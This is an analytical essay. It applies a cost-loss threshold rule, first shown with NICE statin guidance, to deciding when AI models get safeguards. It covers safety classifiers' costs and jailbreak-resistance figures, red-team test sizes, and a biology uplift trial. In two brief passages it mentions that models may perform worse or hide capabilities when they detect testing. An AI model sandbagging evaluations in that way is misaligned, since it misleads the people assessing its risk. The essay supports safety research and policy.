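Statins, which lower cholesterol, provide a historical test of the rule because both their price and the risk at which British doctors offered them fell. In July 2014, NICE, which issues guidance to the health service in England, lowered the threshold for preventive treatment from a 20 per cent to a 10 per cent risk of cardiovascular disease within ten years (*Taking further steps to tackle the risk from heart attacks and strokes*, 2014). The guidance recommended that patients try changes such as stopping smoking and exercising more before doctors offered them a statin.

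The threshold here is the risk of a future event, such as a heart attack, whereas the embolism in the earlier example is either already present or absent. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against confusing these cases. If the disease is defined by the event the treatment is meant to prevent, a doctor who includes the risk of that event in both the probability and the loss will count it twice. They avoid this by treating the underlying condition as certain and comparing the risk of the event with a threshold, which is the harm of treatment divided by the proportion of events that treatment prevents. This threshold is again C/(eL), with L equal to one event.

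According to NICE estimates reported in 2023 by Pulse, a magazine for general practitioners, about 40 of every 1,000 people with a 10 per cent risk avoid heart disease or a stroke by taking a statin for ten years. Without treatment, about 100 would have had such an event, so e is about 0.4. A threshold of 10 per cent therefore makes sense if the burden of ten years of statins, including the side effects and the trouble of taking them, is about 4 per cent as bad as a cardiovascular event.

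A year's supply of atorvastatin at 80 mg a day cost £368 when NICE issued its previous guideline in 2008 and £35 by 2014, according to the National Clinical Guideline Centre's *Lipid Modification* (2014), the full guideline behind the change. If 20 per cent had been the right threshold before, and the drug's price had been the whole cost of treatment, the new threshold should have been about 2 per cent rather than the 10 per cent NICE chose.

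One reason for this is that the price is only part of the cost. Böttcher and Felder count the harm of treating a healthy patient as the price of the treatment plus the damage to the patient's health, converted into money. Suppose a drug does £50 worth of damage to anyone who takes it, and would give a sick patient £1,000 worth of health before subtracting that damage and the price. The threshold is then the price plus £50, divided by £1,000. It is 40 per cent at £350, 8.5 per cent at £35, and still 5 per cent if the drug is free. Once a drug is cheap, further price cuts matter much less than better information about its side effects.

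NICE's documents suggest that price was not the main reason it chose 10 per cent. In its announcement, NICE said it was lowering the threshold because the drugs' effectiveness was "now well proven" and their cost had fallen. But in an economic model that Ward produced for NICE in 2005, statins at £317 a year were already cost-effective at a 10 per cent risk for men and women up to the age of 65. This meant that they cost less than £20,000 per quality-adjusted life year, which is a year of full health or its equivalent. At age 75 they met this test only above a risk of 22 per cent for men and 17 per cent for women, so cheaper drugs probably mattered more for older people. Ward's model also discounted future costs more heavily than future benefits, which favoured statins. The National Clinical Guideline Centre could not say whether this outweighed the effect of the higher price.

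By 2014, statins were cheap enough that cost alone would have supported a threshold below 10 per cent. In the Centre's new model, a lower dose of atorvastatin, 20 mg, was cost-effective compared with weaker statins above a risk of 6.8 per cent, and weaker statins were cost-effective compared with no treatment at any realistic risk. For a man of 60 with a 10 per cent risk, this dose of atorvastatin cost only £4,125 per quality-adjusted life year. The committee nevertheless chose 10 per cent because it was unsure how common side effects were outside clinical trials, how large the benefits were, and how accurate the risk calculator was.

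Because statins were worthwhile even at fairly low risks, the committee also considered offering them to everyone above a certain age, instead of using the risk calculator to decide who should be offered treatment. One would expect this when treatment becomes cheap, because there is less to gain from identifying the people who do not need it. The committee rejected the idea because any age limit would be somewhat arbitrary, and because it wanted to draw attention to younger people with other risk factors.

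Price had a clearer effect on the choice of statin for people who already had heart disease. In the 2008 analysis, atorvastatin at 80 mg cost £28,361 per quality-adjusted life year for patients with coronary heart disease but no acute coronary syndrome (a heart attack or similar emergency), which was too much. The analysts then replaced its £368 price with the £65 price of simvastatin, another strong statin, and assumed that the two worked equally well. At the lower price, strong statins were more effective than weaker ones and also cheaper overall. The price alone changed the recommended treatment, since the patients and the assumed benefits were the same. By 2014, when atorvastatin at this dose cost £35, NICE recommended starting it in most people with cardiovascular disease.

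Later revisions have kept the 10 per cent threshold. In January 2023, NICE's *More people could benefit from statins to reduce risk of heart attacks* proposed that doctors should still offer statins at 10 per cent but could also consider them for people at lower risk. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Draft NICE guidance says statins can now be considered for people* attributes the wider access to new evidence on side effects. NICE's *Rationale and impact*, which explains the final guidance, says that about 16 per cent of people taking strong statins report muscle pain but that the drug causes only about one in twelve of these cases. The drug therefore causes muscle pain in a little over 1 per cent of these users. Evidence of this kind lowers H even if the price stays the same.

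NICE acknowledged that statins were cost-effective for people with a risk below 10 per cent but decided not to lower the threshold for offering them. Only about half of people with a risk of 10 per cent or more were taking drugs to lower their cholesterol, as were 60 per cent of those with a risk of 20 per cent or more. The committee thought that increasing these numbers would prevent more disease than offering statins to people at lower risk, fewer of whom would probably want them. This is a reason for doctors to concentrate on the patients with most to gain. A statin may still be worthwhile for someone with a 7 per cent risk who asks for one, and NICE now allows doctors to prescribe it.

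The next revision, in December 2023, set a cholesterol target for people who already have cardiovascular disease (NICE, *Update information*, 2023). Cost determined this threshold more directly. NICE found that adding further treatments to a statin, including injections, was cost-effective for people with LDL cholesterol above 2.2 millimoles per litre, and probably above 2.0, but that a target of 1.8 was not cost-effective. Adding only ezetimibe, a pill, was cost-effective at any level.

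## What are the cost and the loss when an AI model is designated dangerous?

The expense table also applies to designating a model dangerous, with the dangerous capability in place of frost. Here p is the probability that the model has the capability, and L is the expected harm if it does and the developer releases it without safeguards. C is the cost of the safeguards, which includes extra computing, harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses, a later release, and useful work that people cannot do without access.

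L includes all the other uncertainties, namely whether someone wants to misuse the model, gets access to it and succeeds, and how much damage results. If an unguarded model with the capability would create a 1 per cent chance each year of an attack that does $100 billion of damage, L is $1 billion a year. A developer who took p to be the chance that the model leads to an attack would count the 1 per cent twice, the mistake that Djulbegovic and colleagues warn doctors about.

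*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes a different mistake. Companies setting capability thresholds seemed to ask mostly whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, and less often how likely that was. This can make the thresholds too strict, because attackers may never get access to the model, or society may have strengthened its defences. In the cost-loss rule, L should be the average harm, but these companies were using something close to the worst possible harm.

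L should also include only the harm the model adds. Koessler and colleagues recommend measuring this in absolute terms, since a 5 per cent rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in shark attack deaths. It is less clear what to compare the model with. If a rival already offers the same capability without safeguards, guarding this model may prevent little harm. But if every developer reasons this way, each may act recklessly because it expects the others to.

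The cost and the loss must also cover the same period. A year is convenient for a company's accounts, but developing a biological weapon may take several years, so an estimate of one year's harm could leave out the harm from such a weapon.

### Estimating the loss from cyberattacks

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, estimate the harm from each kind of attack by multiplying three quantities:

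expected harm = attempts per year × share that succeed × harm per success

They start from an estimate by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide this cost among ten kinds of attack, then estimate how many attempts a very capable model would add and how often those would succeed. Their example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026.

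The estimate for ransomware attacks on large companies is based on an assumed 50,000 attempts a year without AI and another 5,000 because of the model. If 60 per cent of the extra attempts succeed and each success does $4 million of damage, the added harm is $12 billion a year. The 60 per cent comes from a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, in which the model completed a simulated 32-step intrusion in six out of ten tries. The added harm from all ten kinds of attack totals $67.9 billion a year if the public can use the model freely online.

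Only $18 billion of this belongs in the L that a designation requires, because only that part depends on whether the model has the capability. By the same calculation, a model that never completed the simulated intrusion would still add about $49.9 billion, nearly all of it from phishing, common malware and similar crimes. That $49.9 billion may well justify safeguards regardless of the test result.

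Even the $18 billion is very uncertain. Anterola and colleagues chose the figures for the ten kinds of attack so that they would add up to $500 billion, and every result is proportional to that total. They also estimated the success rate for attacks on large companies by multiplying the chances of getting through each stage. This gave about 8 per cent instead of 60, which would reduce the $12 billion to about $1.7 billion, and they do not resolve the discrepancy.

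The calculation also ignores the help the same model could give defenders. If that help halved the added harm from the most common crimes, the total would fall from $67.9 billion to $43.1 billion. One could instead count the lost help as a cost of restricting access, but counting it both ways would make restrictions look worse than they are.

Anterola and colleagues make only one strong claim, that unrestricted public access adds more than $1 billion of harm a year across the whole range of estimates for total cybercrime. They take the $1 billion threshold from SB-53, a California law on advanced AI, which applies it to damage from a single incident. Their total consists mostly of small crimes spread over a year, so exceeding $1 billion does not mean that the model would cause a catastrophe as the law defines it.

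Such a rough estimate can still be good enough when the safeguard is cheap. Suppose a safeguard costs $6 million a year and averts half the loss, L. The action threshold is 0.07 per cent if L is $18 billion and 0.7 per cent if L is $1.8 billion. A tenfold error in L would therefore change the decision only if the probability that the model has the capability is between those two thresholds.

Better estimates would have to allow for links between attacks. Criminals may use stolen passwords to plant ransomware, for example, but Anterola and colleagues treat the two crimes as separate. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose modeling such links with Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables in which the probabilities for each one depend on those that feed into it, so new evidence about one can change the estimates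 for others. They sketch a network for phishing, where AI may make messages more convincing and more numerous but may also improve the filters that catch them. They want companies to adopt a similar method because many existing cyber thresholds depend only on capability tests or narrow scenarios, with little evidence about actual harm.

### Why the biological loss is harder to estimate

Researchers can correct a bad estimate of cybercrime using police reports, insurance claims and surveys of victims. They have no comparable record for biological attacks, because there have been effectively no successful sophisticated ones in modern times. Experts can estimate how often people would attempt such an attack with a model's help, how often they would succeed and how many people would die, but they have no observed outcomes to check those estimates against.

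Anterola and colleagues break the process into stages and multiply the chances of completing each one. Most tests of AI models cover the early stages, where the obstacle is a lack of information, and models already score near the maximum on some of these tests. The later stages require materials and practical skill. If a person already had an even chance of getting the information right, perfect advice could at most double their overall chance of success, however high the model's test scores were.

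This is somewhat reassuring, but only if the later stages stay difficult, and laboratory automation and specialised biological software may make them easier. Multiplying the probabilities of the stages can also understate the risk when a stage can be completed in more than one way.

The direct evidence is limited. In 2024, RAND compared attack plans made by teams using only the internet with plans made by teams that also had a language model, and found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. In Anthropic's own trials, people with access to Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high on laboratory protocols as people without it, and people with Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. These trials were small and Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so the differences between models may be due to chance.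 A model may also perform worse when it detects that it is being tested.

For these reasons, Anterola and colleagues decline to give a figure for the biological loss. Koessler and colleagues take a similar view of AI risk estimates in general. They recommend that companies use risk estimates to help set capability thresholds, but base their decisions mainly on those thresholds, because capability tests are much more reliable than estimates of harm.

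The cost-loss rule can still help when L is uncertain, because it shows how large L must be to justify a safeguard. Protection is worthwhile when pL is greater than C/e. For a safeguard that costs $6 million a year and averts half the loss, C/e is $12 million. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the model has the capability, L must exceed $120 million a year, the expected loss from a one-in-a-thousand annual chance of an attack that does $120 billion of damage. Experts who cannot agree on an estimate of L may still agree that it is above that level. They are less likely to agree about a safeguard that costs fifty times as much, because the annual chance of such an attack would then have to exceed one in twenty.

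They would also have to agree on how to value very large disasters. The Dutch nuclear regulator requires an accident that kills ten times as many people to be a hundred times less likely. Applying the same principle to AI would give a large attack more weight than its average harm implies, and would therefore lower the action threshold.

### What the classifiers cost

The costs of safeguards are easier to measure than the harm they prevent. The best published figures are for the classifiers Anthropic uses to block conversations likely to help someone make weapons.

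*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reported that the classifiers added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model and raised the share of requests it refused by 0.38 percentage points, or about one request in 260. A year later, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reported roughly 1 per cent extra computing and a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent, or one request in 2,000.

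Much of the saving came from checking most conversations less thoroughly. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage system. The first stage uses very little compute because it reuses calculations the model has already made while writing its answer. It passes about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a classifier that uses more compute, so a suspicious but harmless request usually gets a second check before the system refuses it.

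These figures are easy to misread because they have different baselines. The 3.5 per cent computing cost that Cunningham and colleagues list in a table for the new system is a percentage of the older classifiers' cost. If those classifiers added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model, the new system would add about 0.8 per cent, which is close to Anthropic's figure. Cunningham and colleagues also report a fortyfold saving relative to an experimental design that cost 50 per cent more than the older classifiers. Compared with the older classifiers, the saving is about 29-fold.

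The 1 per cent figure is for Claude Opus 4 traffic, whereas the refusal rate comes from a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. A classifier adds a larger percentage of computing to a model that needs less computing to run, so the increase for a small model could be well above 1 per cent.

The fall in refusals is also less certain than the fall in computing. Anthropic reports an 87 per cent drop, from the original 0.38 per cent of requests to 0.05 per cent. But when Cunningham and colleagues built their own version of the older design, it refused only 0.073 per cent, which makes the drop about a third. Two of their intermediate designs refused fewer requests than the final system. Some users may also be refused more often than average, since the low-compute first-stage check, when tested on its own, flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

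The effectiveness of the classifiers, e, is harder to work out from the published results. In automated tests, Sharma and colleagues found that the guarded model refused more than 95 per cent of attempts to get round its safeguards, compared with 14 per cent without the classifiers. But e is not necessarily 0.95, because a determined person can try many times. If each attempt had an independent 4.4 per cent chance of success, twenty attempts would give him a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. But Sharma and colleagues argue that a novice would need detailed and correct answers to most of his questions, so one success might not help him much. The value of e depends on whether the chance to try repeatedly matters more than the need for many good answers.

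### The effect on the threshold

An invented example shows what the fall in computing costs could do to the threshold. Suppose a developer spends $100 million a year running a model. L is $1 billion a year, and the classifiers avert half of it. At the 2025 rate they cost $23.7 million, so the threshold is:

p* = 23.7/(0.5 × 1,000) = 4.7 per cent

At the 2026 rate they cost $1 million:

p* = 1/(0.5 × 1,000) = 0.2 per cent

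At the older price, the developer should apply the classifiers if the chance that the model has the capability is at least about 1 in 21. At the newer price, a 1 in 500 chance is enough.

The cost should also include wrongly refused requests. Suppose the model handles 10 billion requests a year and each wrong refusal costs $1 in the user's wasted time and the developer's lost business. If we treat all the reported refusals as mistakes, they cost $38 million with the older classifiers and $5 million with the newer ones. Moving to the newer classifiers then lowers the total cost from $61.7 million to $6 million, and the threshold from 12.3 per cent to 1.2 per cent.

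Wrong refusals now account for five-sixths of the cost, so the price of computing matters less, as the price of the drug does with statins. Free computing would lower the threshold only from 1.2 to 1 per cent, whereas halving the number of wrong refusals would lower it to 0.7 per cent.

### Who pays for the harm?

These thresholds count the whole loss, whoever suffers it. A developer might consider only the part that it would have to pay for itself through lawsuits, fines or lost customers. If it pays the full cost of the safeguard but bears only a share b of the loss, its private threshold is:

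private p* = C/(e × b × L)

If the developer bears 1 per cent of the loss, its private threshold is a hundred times the social one. If we count only the cost of computing, the threshold rises from 0.2 per cent to 20 per cent for the newer classifiers and from 4.7 per cent to 474 per cent for the older ones. A developer that cared only about its own expenses would therefore not have bought the older classifiers even if it were certain that the model was dangerous.

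The private cost can also differ from the social cost. Users bear part of the cost of wrong refusals. If they bear $4 million of the $5 million in the example, the newer classifiers cost the developer $2 million instead of the full $6 million, and its private threshold is 40 per cent instead of 120 per cent. Delay is likely to cost the developer more than it costs society. A developer that releases a model three months late may lose customers to a rival, but those customers still get a model. Restricting access can cost society more than it costs the developer, because the developer's revenue may not reflect the value of a scientific discovery that someone would have made with the model.

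Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators should ideally decide how much risk is acceptable, because the people harmed are mostly outside the company. A regulator would still depend on the developer for much of the evidence, because the developer knows what its model can do and how people use it, although the government has intelligence about possible attackers. A developer that has to act when estimated risk exceeds a fixed level also has a reason to produce low estimates. One remedy is to have different assessors estimate different steps leading to harm, so that no single assessor can steer the overall result.

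Existing law does not always impose a social threshold. Anterola and colleagues point out that SB-53 penalises a developer for breaking its own safety framework, but not for failing to meet a standard common to all developers. A company can therefore comply with this part of the law by setting itself a high threshold and keeping to it. Its rivals may then feel pressure to match this weaker standard, so one company's private threshold can influence all the others.

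### A ladder of safeguards

The calculations so far compare one safeguard with none. Developers usually have several options, and as with the rain warnings, the threshold for each step up is the extra cost divided by the extra loss it averts.

The figures in the next table are invented, and L is again $1 billion a year. Each row gives the cost and effectiveness of the whole package at that level, and the last column gives the threshold for moving up from the level in the row above.

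| Level of protection | Total cost | Share of loss averted | Extra cost | Extra loss averted if the danger is real | Threshold for this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | $1m | 0.3 | $1m | $300m | 0.3% |
| Classifiers | $6m | 0.6 | $5m | $300m | 1.7% |
| Restricted access | $60m | 0.8 | $54m | $200m | 27% |
| No release | $200m | 1.0 | $140m | $200m | 70% |

A developer that estimates a 1 per cent probability that its model is dangerous should therefore only monitor it. At 10 per cent, the developer should add classifiers, and it should restrict access only above 27 per cent.

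Comparing restricted access with doing nothing gives a very different answer. Restricted access costs $60 million and averts $800 million of harm if the danger is real, so it seems worthwhile above 7.5 per cent. To see why this is misleading, suppose the probability is 10 per cent. The expected expense of each option is its cost plus the expected harm that remains:

| Option | Cost | Expected remaining harm | Total |
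|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $100m | $100m |
| Monitoring | $1m | $70m | $71m |
| Classifiers | $6m | $40m | $46m |
| Restricted access | $60m | $20m | $80m |
| No release | $200m | $0 | $200m |

Restricted access is $20 million better than doing nothing but $34 million worse than classifiers. The comparison with doing nothing counts the prevention of $60 million of expected harm as a benefit of restricted access, although classifiers would have prevented that harm for a tenth of the price. Moving from classifiers to restricted access costs another $54 million and prevents only another $20 million of expected harm. For the same reason, people debating whether to release a model at all will set the threshold for withholding it too low if they ignore the cheaper options. Withholding the model seems worthwhile above 20 per cent when the only alternative is an unguarded release, but above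 70 per cent when restricted access is available.

A cheap safeguard can therefore raise the threshold for a more drastic one. In the earlier example, the older classifiers cost $61.7 million, which is more than restricted access, and they are less effective, so a developer should never choose them. It would move straight from monitoring to restricted access at a threshold of 11.8 per cent, because restricting access costs another $59 million and averts another $500 million in losses. With the newer classifiers, the developer should add them above a probability of 1.7 per cent and restrict access only when the probability reaches 27 per cent. At a probability of 15 or 20 per cent, users whom the developer would otherwise have shut out can keep using the model.

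These results are sensitive to how much of the loss each level averts, and little is known about that. Anterola and colleagues assume that, relative to open public access, limiting access to vetted users would alone cut the added cyber harm by more than 99 per cent, while safety filters would cut it by about 42 per cent. They describe these figures as unsourced assumptions. If restricted access averted 99.5 per cent of the loss in the ladder instead of 80 per cent, its threshold would fall from 27 to about 14 per cent. Restricted access would avert less if the most likely attackers were skilled groups that could pass the vetting. Anterola and colleagues assume that vetted access excludes nearly all low-skilled criminals but leaves about 9 per cent of the harm from attacks by states.

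Some regulators deliberately require more protection than the ladder's thresholds would provide. Koessler and colleagues describe an approach in which risk above a certain level is unacceptable, whatever it would cost to reduce. Below that level, companies must keep reducing the risk until the cost of further measures would be "grossly disproportionate" to the harm they prevent. If a regulator took this to mean ten times the harm prevented, each threshold would fall to a tenth of its value, and a developer would have to restrict access at a probability of 2.7 per cent. A developer that counted only 1 per cent of the loss would not pay even for monitoring until the probability reached 33 per cent.

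## How much evidence does a low threshold require?

A developer needs an estimate of the probability that its model is dangerous to use the ladder of safeguards. It will usually start with a rough estimate and revise it as test results come in. The estimate before a test is the prior probability. How far a result should move that estimate depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the result is if the model is dangerous than if it is not.

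The likelihood ratio of an abnormal exercise test for heart disease is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate, 70/15, or 4.67. A normal result has a likelihood ratio of 30/85, or 0.35. A ratio above 1 makes disease more likely, a ratio below 1 makes it less likely, and a ratio of exactly 1 doesn't change the probability.

Updating is easiest with odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a probability of 90 per cent means odds of 9. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, then needs only one multiplication:

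new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

This is how the exercise test changed the probability for the man with typical angina. His odds of 9 to 1 (90 per cent) rise to 42 to 1 (98 per cent) after an abnormal result and fall to 3.2 to 1 (76 per cent) after a normal one.

### The likelihood ratio that a threshold requires

Protection is worthwhile if the probability of danger is above p* once the evidence is in. In terms of odds, this means:

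prior odds × likelihood ratio > p*/(1 − p*)

Dividing both sides by the prior odds gives the likelihood ratio that the evidence must reach:

required likelihood ratio = [p*/(1 − p*)] / prior odds

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that its new model has a dangerous capability, so the prior odds are 1/99. With the older classifiers, whose computing costs put the threshold at 4.7 per cent, the required likelihood ratio is 4.9, so the developer should add them only if it finds evidence that favours danger by about 5 to 1. With the newer classifiers, whose threshold is 0.2 per cent, the required ratio is 0.2. The developer should add these without waiting for more evidence, and leave them off only if it finds evidence that favours safety by about 5 to 1.

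Counting models gives the same answer. If there were 10,000 models like this one, 100 would have the dangerous capability. If half of the dangerous models and a tenth of the harmless ones produce a worrying test result, that makes 50 dangerous models and 990 harmless ones. About 4.8 per cent of the models with a worrying result are then dangerous, which is just enough to justify the older classifiers. If a tenth of the dangerous models and half of the harmless ones produce a reassuring result, that makes 10 dangerous models and 4,950 harmless ones, so about 0.2 per cent of the models with a reassuring result are dangerous.

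### When the burden of proof reverses

If the threshold is above the prior, a developer with no evidence should go without the safeguard, and anyone who wants it has to produce evidence of danger (ruling in). If the threshold is below the prior, the developer should apply the safeguard by default, and anyone who wants to omit it has to produce evidence of safety (ruling out). The burden of proof shifts where the threshold p* equals the prior and the required likelihood ratio is 1. In the classifier example, it shifted because computing became cheaper, not because anyone had learned something new about the model.

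The reversal matters most when the available tests are weak. If the best test can favour danger or safety by only 2 to 1, it can move a 1 per cent prior up to 2 per cent or down to 0.5 per cent. Whatever the result, the developer would omit the older classifiers and use the newer ones. If the threshold is only slightly below the prior, however, the developer needs little evidence of safety to omit the safeguard. At a threshold of 0.9 per cent, evidence of 1.1 to 1 for safety would be enough.

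Researchers often judge AI models by a standard suited to confirming a risk. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a large study at Amazon of uplift, which is how much using a model increases a person's ability to cause harm. Participants with little or no relevant training planned simulated chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, some with a model and some with only a search engine, and experts graded the plans. The framework counts uplift as material only if it is statistically significant and large enough to matter. By that standard, the study confirmed uplift only for radiological weapons.

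A significance test limits the rate of false alarms, usually to 5 per cent, whatever the safeguard costs. It doesn't limit misses, so a small study can miss a real danger. Gupta and colleagues separate preliminary signals from confirmed findings. That distinction is useful here because a costly safeguard may need a confirmed finding, while a cheap one may need only a signal, or no evidence at all.

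### How many clean tests does ruling out take?

Ruling out often means running many tests and finding nothing wrong. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how many clean results this takes when testers try to make a model produce harmful output. Kaur's rule allows release if the likelihood ratio is no higher than:

τ = 1/(loss ratio × prior odds)

The loss ratio is the loss from releasing an unsafe model divided by the loss from an unnecessary delay. In the doctors' notation, this ratio is B/H. Since H/B equals the odds of p*, Kaur's rule is the formula derived above.

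Kaur's main example is a regulator who considers an unsafe release a hundred times as costly as a delay, and who thinks the model is as likely to be unsafe as not. τ is then 0.01, so the evidence must favour safety by 100 to 1. Kaur compares an unsafe model, which produces harmful output in a share h of trials, with an acceptable model that does so half as often. The likelihood ratio of n clean trials in a row is:

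[(1 − h)/(1 − h/2)]^n

When h is small, one clean trial provides almost no evidence, because either model would probably have passed it. The table gives the number of clean trials that Kaur's regulator needs. The last column gives the number for a developer with a 1 per cent prior and a 0.2 per cent threshold, calculated with the same formula.

| Harm rate of the unsafe model | Clean trials for 100 to 1 (Kaur's regulator) | Clean trials for about 5 to 1 (newer classifiers) |
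|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 915 | about 320 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,204 | about 3,200 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 92,097 | about 32,000 |

The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 items, and the widely cited AdvBench has 520. Either is big enough for the developer if an unsafe model would fail one trial in a hundred. If it would fail only one in 10,000, a clean run on AdvBench has a likelihood ratio of 0.97, which should barely change anyone's estimate of whether the model is unsafe.

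Halving the cost of a safeguard halves the threshold for using it. At a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, it then takes about 1,400 more clean trials to justify leaving the safeguard off.

These numbers assume that the trials are roughly independent, but test writers often produce many variations on one prompt, and a model that handles one variation safely will probably handle the others safely. If each prompt has 25 variations and the results within each group have a correlation of 0.1, Kaur's approximate correction divides the sample size by 3.4. The regulator's 915 trials would then count as about 270 independent trials. The number of trials needed also depends on the comparison model. If an acceptable model would never produce harmful output, about half as many would be enough.

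Skilled testers can get much more evidence from each attempt. Suppose a team that adapts its approach as it goes would succeed against 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. If the team fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or 1 to 9, so one failed campaign would be enough for the developer in the table and three for Kaur's regulator. But if the team would also succeed against 85 per cent of acceptable models, its failure would favour safety by only 1.5 to 1. Testers therefore need to know both success rates. They can estimate the first by trying their methods on a model that is known to have the capability, and Kaur notes that laboratories often build such models but almost never report the result. That estimate will be too high if the model under test recognises that it is being tested and hides what it can do.

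Kaur's paper is a July 2026 single-author preprint from the research laboratory of APIsec, a security company. Anyone can check the formulas, which Kaur describes as elementary, but the harm rates are assumptions, and Kaur does not claim to know the rate for any kind of weapon. The trials also count harmful output, whereas a designation depends on capability. A model that refuses every request will produce no harmful output even if it has the capability, so testers who want to rule out a capability have to get past the refusals first.

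### A null result in the laboratory

Trials with human participants measure uplift more directly. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a relatively safe virus. Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent).

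We can calculate a likelihood ratio from these nine successes. If the models made no difference, there was a 25 per cent chance that exactly four of the nine would be in the group with models. The table shows how this chance falls if the models help, and how the result changes a 1 per cent prior that they help that much.

| Effect of models on the odds of success | Chance of four successes out of nine | Likelihood ratio | Probability after the trial |
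|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1% | | |
| Doubled | 10.5% | 0.42 | 0.42% |
| Tripled | 4.1% | 0.16 | 0.16% |

If doubling a novice's odds counts as dangerous, the trial favours safety by only 2.4 to 1. The developer should keep the newer classifiers because the probability of danger stays above their threshold of 0.2 per cent, but should not buy the older ones because it is far below their threshold of 4.7 per cent. People can therefore accept the trial's result whether they want the cheap safeguard or oppose the costly one.

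If only a tripling counts as dangerous, the result is just strong enough to justify omitting the newer classifiers. But one or two lucky participants could have changed that result, according to *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial. With two more successes in the group with models, the probability after the trial would have been 0.38 per cent, and the developer should have kept the newer classifiers.

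The trial had low statistical power because the tasks were harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.

The researchers combined the results of all five tasks, a method they chose after seeing the main outcome. They estimated that people with models were 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical task, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability of some benefit at 85.5 per cent. Models therefore probably give a modest benefit and are unlikely to give a very large one. The interval ranges from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling, so whether the uplift is big enough to count as dangerous remains uncertain.

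The trial also tested models from mid-2025. Newer models may well be more helpful, since the participants' models often gave them wrong DNA sequences and reagents. Suppose that if a model is dangerous today, there is only an even chance that its predecessor would have been dangerous in the trial. The likelihood ratio for a tripling then weakens from 0.16 to 0.58, the probability of danger is about 0.6 per cent, and the developer should keep the newer classifiers after all. Hong and colleagues warn against using the trial to estimate the worst-case risk from the most advanced models.

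The trial made the task easier in one respect, by giving participants a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, which a real attacker would have to find. This is a reason to use a lower L, and therefore a higher threshold, but it does not make the models less capable.

No newer laboratory trial has replaced this one. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a September review, still cites it for the effect of models on novices' laboratory work. In a post published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's authors notes that four new frontier models came out during the trial. He proposes repeating such trials about twice a year. He also recommends that companies develop safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them, because good classifiers can take months to build.

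Studies on computers have found much larger effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The likelihood ratio of this result as evidence of danger depends on how often a model that was no help in a laboratory would do equally well. The two studies used models of the same generation, so a large effect on a computer can evidently accompany a small or uncertain one at the bench. According to the post from METR, low scores on tests of the models themselves used to help rule out danger, but models now beat experts on most biology benchmarks, so developers can no longer rely on those tests for reassurance.

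### Where the prior comes from

All these calculations used a 1 per cent prior as an example. A developer could ask experts for a prior or base one on earlier models, although each new model is more capable than the last and nobody knows for certain which earlier ones were dangerous. Either way, it must not count the same evidence twice. If high benchmark scores are the reason for a prior of 10 per cent, the developer cannot use those scores again to raise it.

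In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about the laboratory trial. Before seeing the trial's result, the respondents estimated the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3 per cent, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 per cent to 1 per cent, a 200-fold range. This suggests that two reasonable people could have very different priors about a model, though the estimates cannot serve as p in the threshold rule because they include laboratory accidents and attacks without AI.

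Subject expertise did not guarantee a good forecast of the trial. The median respondent expected 12 per cent of participants to succeed without models and 27 per cent with them. The actual figures were 6.6 and 5.2 per cent. The superforecasters' medians of 8 and 16 per cent were much closer to these than the virologists' 30 and 40 per cent. But the virologists were less wrong about uplift, since their medians imply that models would raise the success rate by a third, whereas the superforecasters' imply that it would double.

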